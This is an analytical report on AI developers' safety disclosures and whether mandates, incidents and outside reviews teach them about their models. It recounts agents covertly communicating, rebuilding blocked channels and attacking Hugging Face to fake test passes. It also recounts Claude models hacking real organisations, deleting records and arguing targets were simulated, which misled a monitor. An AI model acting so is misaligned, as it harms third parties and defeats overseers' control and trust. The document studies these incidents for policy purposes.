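The 2024 edition contains weak evidence that answering outsiders' questions changes how a company handles information. According to the researchers, companies developed internal processes for preparing their submissions, and someone presumably had to collect facts from several teams. But one of the most common new disclosures was that a company did not use human labour to create training data, which the company probably already knew.

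### Scoring companies against their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to publish safety evaluations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers only in material the companies had released by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

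Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, meaning that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to secure the weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept the promise without publishing proof.

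Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and especially whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Researchers need the same information to tell whether a mandate has taught a developer anything. Companies would be tempted to take too much credit, but even a flattering answer would be more useful than a list of tests without the reasons for running them.

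Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to the researchers asking for things that nobody in the industry does.

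Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a serious gap under SB 53, which holds developers only to what their frameworks promise, but it matters less for signatories of the EU's code of practice, which requires open-ended testing.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding companies to account. That would support the idea that developers learn from writing such documents. However, the paper's evidence is mostly that the wording is too vague for outsiders to check, and vague wording may not help staff much either.

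### What developers usually publish and leave out

Developers usually publish benchmark scores and the results of some risk tests, but too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. The 2025 transparency index found this pattern across most of its sample, and also found that only some companies let third-party evaluators assess their models before release.

Readers often need to know how much elicitation the testers did. The testers know how many attempts they made and which tools they gave the model, but an executive who reads only the summary may not. A fuller report could inform the people who approve a release, even if the testers learned nothing from it.

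The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, including elicitation. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on evidence from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. No company received more than a C+ for risk assessment, which covers internal and external tests. The index credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for autonomous research and scheming, and criticises xAI for having no data on AI research ability. The grades may depend partly on how well a company explains itself, since a developer that tests carefully but ignores the survey gives the panel less evidence.

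Companies also rarely say precisely what result would be dangerous enough to stop a release. In Stelling and colleagues' study, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The public documents may well be vague because executives have not agreed on a limit within the company.

### Models that developers use themselves

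System cards mostly describe models that a company is releasing, but developers also use models for important work inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that carry out AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models or maintain the developer's infrastructure. Some of these models are also sold to the public. A flawed model could affect its successors, for example by inserting weaknesses into the training code.

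Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies which facts about internal use companies should disclose. Developers have volunteered a few. Anthropic said that it widely used its Mythos model internally during the later stages of development, and OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Neither statement includes how often a person checked the model's work.

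Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how long models typically work without human direction. They also ask whether anyone has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. A company could use existing records to answer some of their other questions, such as how many employees have access to a model. But it might have to start measuring human review to report it, and the result could surprise managers who assumed that people were checking most changes.

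The proposal also shows why a company might prefer not to measure. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing long unsupervised runs could attract regulators' attention, even if the company published only a summary. They think developers should want the information anyway, because it lets them fix problems before an accident. They recommend giving the most sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This would protect trade secrets, but a developer that fears the regulator more than the public would still have a reason not to measure.

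The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of deploying a model internally before broad internal use begins. Staff may have been relying on a model for months by the time its system card appears.

### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that by September civil society groups were worried that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments because of the new way it released models.

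The publication date of a late report doesn't show whether the testing was also late. If Google's staff had finished their evaluations before the release and were slow to write them up, the people who approved the model had the results and only the public was left waiting. If the staff were still testing at the release, those people made their decision without the results.

Reports of shorter testing periods raise greater concern about how well developers know their own systems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Automated tests can check many things in a few days, but people need time to notice odd results and design tests to investigate them.

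In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Other leading laboratories had been criticised for delays in publishing theirs, but xAI appeared to have skipped the report entirely (Fortune, 2025). The company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, so outsiders could not verify that the tests had taken place.

### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by February The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model had gone through its full testing process, so the dispute was mainly about whether the company's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with a high cyberattack risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the watchdog's interpretation but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only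 if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

In its second complaint, in September, the Midas Project says that some of OpenAI's assessments are missing. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the new legal requirements. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In each category the model should receive a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

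OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as still the foundation of its approach. Under that policy it put Astra in the highest category for cyberattack risk. But The Midas Project says that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, the new legal framework includes a risk that OpenAI's established process did not cover, and the company went ahead with all three releases without publishing an assessment of that risk.

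OpenAI did publish some relevant results. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it says the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as deleting data or getting around controls. That comparison shows improvement, but both models could still be dangerous. Assigning a tier would require judging how dangerous Astra was in absolute terms. OpenAI may have made that judgement privately, in which case it lost no knowledge by leaving out the tiers. If it didn't, it missed a chance to learn about its model by following its own rules.

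California has not publicly ruled on either complaint. Fortune reported in February that, after the first, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. About two weeks after the second, the state served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of its investigation into incidents involving the company's models, including a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In announcing the subpoena, the California Department of Justice said it was continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

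California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. On its first page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state also says OpenAI claims it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If both allegations are true, OpenAI had a lot of evidence about loss of control that it did not share and still failed to notice the most serious case for days, and scoring its system cards could not have revealed either fact.

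### Before and after the law

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said the law would require the kinds of transparency that it and other laboratories already practised voluntarily. The law might have made more difference to companies that published little, but xAI's record is discouraging. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4, the company (by then called SpaceXAI) released Grok 4.5, again without a model card, according to the trade publication Forkast. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports The Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing a transparency report.

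The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Some additions, such as OpenAI's loss-of-control category, could lead a company to learn something about its own systems. But the institute also found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if they came close to certain dangers.

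In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each company's own announcement or list of changes. Companies had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these, and for another 34% they mentioned the general kind of commitment but did not fully identify the change. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place.

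Some of these changes affect what a company has to measure. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, for example by doubling them. It later replaced the dates with "historical rates" and dropped the example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Staff need figures for the earlier period to decide whether progress has doubled, but they could apply the new wording with less exact measurements.

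Zhu also compared revisions from before and after January 2026. Companies did not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. SB 53 did not clearly make companies more candid about what they had changed, but eight revisions are far too few to rule out an effect. Another weakness is that Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and AI models rather than independent people checked the coding. When two other models coded a sample, their figures differed from Zhu's by three to six percentage points, compared with a difference of about seven points between the two periods.

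These numbers concern frameworks. System cards would be harder to compare fairly, because newer models can do more, which gives developers more to test and report whatever the law requires. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, also says that voluntary commitments and recent laws both increasingly favour disclosing information privately rather than publicly. A shorter public report might therefore accompany a more detailed confidential one.

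Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. The list would mainly serve outsiders, but it might also inform the company. Zhu considers an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, that specialised staff each see their own part of an organisation and nobody sees how far the whole has drifted from its rules. People who summarise a revision may describe the changes they intended and overlook the rest. This can't explain all the omissions, because companies failed to identify fully 70% of the weakened commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. That difference looks more like a preference for announcing good news. Still, a board member who approves a revision based on such a summary may not know what the company has stopped promising to test.

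## Cases in which outside pressure led developers to discover facts about their models

Published documents seldom show when a company discovered a fact about its models. Incident reports are more useful because investigators usually date both the event and its discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic published several such reports in 2026, most of them about models that had attacked outside systems during tests the companies believed were sealed off. A victim, a competitor or an invited reviewer prompted most of the discoveries, and there is little evidence that a disclosure law prompted any of them.

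### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in mid-July 2026. It announced the attack on July 16, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entire attack to an autonomous AI system. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of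 them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could fake a pass.

OpenAI had a warning days earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents overloaded an internal software store in early July and caused an outage. Staff investigated and found that agents had compromised it. The staff then cleared the agents' message board, repaired the weakness by July 6 and resumed training, believing they had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents set up a new board by a different route.

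OpenAI began looking for a cause only after the outage, and its staff stopped once they had found one. They learned that agents had got through a particular weakness, but not how persistently the same agents would search for another. By OpenAI's later account, which Wijk and colleagues cite, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the company could have noticed about two months earlier. Agents that put less strain on the store might have gone unnoticed for longer.

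OpenAI also discovered that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, according to a heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company apparently had the means to catch the attack but was not applying them to this research. It plans to introduce tighter network controls, regular security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and more centralised incident response.

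The attack came to light without the need for a legal duty because the victim was monitoring its own systems and chose to announce what it found, whereas the victims in Anthropic's case were less alert.

### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. Staff found worrying transcripts on the first day and stopped all hacking evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

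In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The internet was in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

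The evidence sat in Anthropic's files for about three months because nobody had searched the transcripts for this kind of event. Anthropic had already run the tests and kept the records, so a duty to test would have made no difference. A duty to report would not have helped either, because California's deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

Routine spot checks would probably also have missed it. The six runs were about one in every 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding any of them. Reviewers needed to know what to search for, and they learned that from OpenAI's disclosure.

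This case comes close to meeting all three conditions for learning from a mandate, although a competitor's public statement, not a mandate, prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic obtained facts that it did not have and had shown no sign of looking for, and those facts reached people with the authority to stop the tests within a day. If OpenAI had only reported the attack to a state office in confidence, Anthropic's staff might never have known to look. The case is therefore a good argument for publishing incidents, though the company that learns most from the publication may not be the one the law compels to publish.

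#### A fourth incident, and a change of mind

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the incidents. In August, before METR had investigated anything, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts for it when they found a set that their first search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic had overlooked it for about seven months. Compiling a report for a regulator could also help a company find what it has missed, provided that the regulator asks for the underlying records as well as a summary.

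The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents also changed. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it thought the models had mostly behaved as intended in a badly built test. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the targets simulated. According to the later assessment, the company should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Researchers reran parts of the episode in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, this time giving the model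 clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

In July, the company reported that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually carried on attacking. The later assessment also reports that another model deleted a victim's records, which the July account did not mention.

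Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. It published a week after it began looking, soon enough to warn other developers but without enough time to get the explanation right. A law with a short deadline for incident reports could lead to similar mistakes, and developers would learn more if it also required a second report some months later.

#### What the company could then test

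Anthropic also learned from the incidents that its pre-release audits had missed misalignment this severe, because the company had never used a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its staff then built one. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, but without the incidents it would have had no reason to measure them.

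Staff also used the transcripts to check their monitoring software. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviours reliably. Another new type of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic could hardly have designed that test in advance. It now sets conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, and it plans to regularly publish findings about its models that don't appear in system cards.

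### What invited reviewers added

METR's investigation at OpenAI was a brief version of an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to staff and internal data. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The reviewers took no payment. OpenAI initially planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice.

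For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts that a simple search had matched to the message board. The reviewers say they deepened their understanding substantially each time and revised the report. If they had stopped after the second visit, their conclusions would have rested on transcripts that the company under review had chosen.

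Some evidence suggests that OpenAI learned from the exercise. Its own report on the incident drew partly on the investigation, and one of its researchers helped the reviewers check whether about 18.8 million stored entries that did not follow the agents' usual message format contained further communication. But OpenAI's staff were still investigating the incident themselves, so nobody can say which findings they would have reached without help.

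The reviewers could not read all the material themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to have AI agents analyse it. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. A developer that relies on such analysis to learn about its models has the same problem.

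The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Those are the answers a developer most needs to prevent a repeat. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation would trace the causes and assess the planned countermeasures, and could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four intrusions initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

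#### How fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's other large review in 2026 concerned AI's acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress in AI, because a company whose models are improving that quickly may have little time to notice and correct problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses an updated version of the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

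The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

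METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A fuller study came out on the same day, November 5. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined results from released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration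 to help from AI.

Anthropic probably didn't learn much from this. The data were its own, and its private report already contained an estimate close to METR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks many outsiders should have expected the result and is surprised that METR's own team did not. The review may still have helped if Anthropic's executives had been relying on the phrase "not yet twice" and now had to consider a figure of 1.97. An independent reading of ambiguous data is also useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

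#### The securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the company said in a November 2 amendment to its prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, but that it had not found that any current model exceeded it and was still assessing its data. In another amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

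METR's assessment appeared between the two filings, but the dates alone don't establish that it changed the company's mind. Anthropic was already examining the question on November 2, and METR's staff had been working with its data since August, so each had plenty of time to influence the other before anything became public. The legal duty to tell investors about material risks when selling shares may also have encouraged Anthropic to make a firmer statement.

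If securities law did play a part, this would be the only case here in which a legal duty to report affected a developer's stated conclusion about its own work. It would be weaker evidence that such a duty leads to discovery, since a company can decide it has crossed a threshold without finding new facts.

#### Access and publication

Reviewers need access to learn anything, and they need the right to publish so that people outside the company can benefit. METR's terms varied widely across its 2026 reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the least demanding review in the table, relied entirely on one internal document.

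| METR review | What the reviewers could use | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and talks with nine researchers | It could redact non-public information | Some context about how it trained and used the main model |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October | The internal version of the risk report | It could redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
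| Anthropic's research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews | It could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Of the three reviews, the one with the deepest access also had the most evidence redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. The company already had the evidence, so it lost no knowledge, but the redactions made it harder for other experts to check METR's reasoning and point out errors that both organisations had missed.

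An earlier METR pilot, covering several companies, had looser rules. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that companies could leave silently at any time, and that METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A company that can leave without anyone knowing risks less by letting reviewers in, so it may show them more. But if it does leave, its competitors and the public won't know to ask why.

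### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with certain safeguards relaxed. Both published the results in August, although no law required the tests or their publication. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

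When rival developers test each other's models, the benefit comes mainly from using different tests, rather than different testers. A company's own evaluations cover only problems its staff have already thought of, and the staff tend to train models until they do well on those evaluations. A rival's tests reflect different concerns. Government testers can also bring different tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own while testing Mythos 5.

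The models were already on sale and anyone could test them, so neither company had to depend on the other's goodwill for long. But this also meant that the developers could make serious corrections only in later models. Each company may also have been polite about its rival's failures because the rival was writing about its failures too. A regulator could keep the benefits and avoid this politeness by asking developers to exchange tests instead of models, and to report the results in confidence before release.

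### The legal cost of having found something

Most of the facts in these cases became public because a company chose to publish them. Google later made its own disclosure, and Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Opponents of mandates can fairly cite this as evidence that developers will investigate and share findings without being forced to. Anthropic did more than victims' complaints required, since the two victims it reached had none.

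The companies were also largely free to choose what they looked for and when. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure had embarrassed OpenAI and shown every other laboratory what to check. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, as Anthropic's victims missed theirs, OpenAI might have disclosed nothing, and Anthropic might not have searched. A system that depends on victims noticing attacks will work badly when models attack organisations with poor security.

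California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, could make other developers more reluctant to count the times they lose control of agents. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and it uses OpenAI's own count of such incidents to support its case. Wagner described the same penalty for knowledge among chemical manufacturers. A lawyer advising another developer could point out that a company that had never counted these incidents would have had no count for the state to use against it.

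But the suit also faults OpenAI for not knowing about the attack until it heard from the victim. If a court accepts that a careful developer would have been monitoring its agents, then failing to monitor them also exposes a developer to damages. Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI anyway, because Hugging Face had already published and the traces led back to OpenAI's agents.

The incentive is worse for a developer in Anthropic's position. It held the only known evidence of intrusions that nobody had reported, and by searching for them it exposed itself to possible claims from organisations that had not known they were victims. Legislators who want more companies to search could limit penalties for incidents that a developer finds itself and promptly reports to the people affected, while keeping full penalties for incidents it could have found but didn't. Aviation regulators have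 long offered pilots similar leniency for reporting their own mistakes.

### Why striking cases are weak evidence

These episodes are known because developers found something alarming. Companies rarely publish reviews that found nothing, and journalists rarely write about them. Nobody can estimate how often outside pressure leads to a discovery without knowing how often it led a developer to search its files and find nothing. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is a partial exception, because the company reported that this larger search found no further serious cases. However, readers know about it only because the smaller search had found some.

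The cases also come almost entirely from two companies that test extensively and keep detailed records. A developer that saves few transcripts, or rarely lets agents run for days at a time, will have no comparable incidents to disclose, so its record will look cleaner even if its models behave no better.

Even in the best-documented cases, it is uncertain whether or when developers would have found the problem without outside pressure. OpenAI's staff might have caught the attack within days from their own logs. Anthropic says live monitoring of its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and it might have introduced such monitoring later in 2026 anyway, as models became more capable. If so, OpenAI's disclosure brought the discovery forward by some months, which was valuable for the victims but a smaller effect than it first appears.

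The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous use. As a result, the company took a less favourable view of its past protection against help with known chemical and biological weapons. It is unclear whether preparing the report led to the discovery. If an employee found the gap while checking a claim for the report, this is one of the best examples of a reporting exercise teaching a developer about its own safeguards, but the security team may have found it already, in which case the report only disclosed what the company knew.

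Developers could settle such questions with little effort. When they open a review of old tests, they could record who or what prompted it. Once a year, they could publish the dates and outcomes of all such reviews, including those that found nothing.

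## Experiments on how test results depend on the tester, and attempts to standardise them

A developer can run every test that a law requires and still draw the wrong conclusion about its model, because a score depends on the tester as well as the model. Two competent teams can give the same model the same questions and get results several points apart. One team may allow the model more time, word the instructions better or use different software to read the answers. Results also vary by chance, because models usually generate text partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

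### Luck and sample size

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes four attempts has a 92% chance of seeing only failures, and may report that the model can't do the task. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, because the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Even after 100 failures in a row, at 95% confidence, a tester can only rule out success rates above about 3%.

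How much this matters depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a network can easily make thousands of attempts and see at once which one worked, whereas someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to check each attempt. Attempts are also rarely fully independent, since a model that lacks a crucial fact may fail every time for the same reason.

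Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, are uncertain in a similar way. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 30% to 50%, so another model that scores 45% may be no better. A tester needs about 1,500 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference between two models. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of those questions, about 600 are enough.

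Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private test of bioweapons knowledge that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4. The test had 33 questions, so a score of 40% would have had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. A developer with a danger threshold of 50% could not tell from that score whether its model was above or below the threshold.

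### How hard the tester tries

Testers have gradually let models use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An early setup for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, allowed 100,000 tokens per problem. Testers later raised the usual limit to a million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured what models could do with far more.

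Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, ten times per task, with a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per try. A model could summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the tries the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

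| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
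| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the first two benchmarks, a tester who stopped at the usual token budget would have recorded scores almost 12 points lower on average. The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the other three benchmarks, the extra tokens added very little, so testers don't always need them.

The frontier AI laws focus more on hacking than on mathematics, and the results for hacking are less reassuring. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier tests in which ten models attempted 71 hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving when the tokens ran out, so even tests this large did not find the limit of what the models could do.

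Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that keeps its old budget to compare new scores with old ones may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Extra submissions helped on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam they added 9 points without feedback and 25 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This scoring is fair for hacking, where an intruder can see whether an attack worked, but it overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't recognise the right answer.

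#### The form of the question

The choice of answer format can completely hide an improvement. Reed and colleagues looked at a test of whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% for both o3 and the older o1 when they had to pick the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

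OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, because it did not exist yet. But an executive who read the original report could reasonably have believed that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill relevant to biological weapons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will lead developers to misjudge risks of this kind more generally.

#### How much effort is enough

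When testing for misuse, a sensible standard is for testers to try as hard as the likely attackers would. One company promises to do this in its safety framework, using fine-tuning, better prompts and teams of models working together. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on that criterion, but wanted the company to state what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

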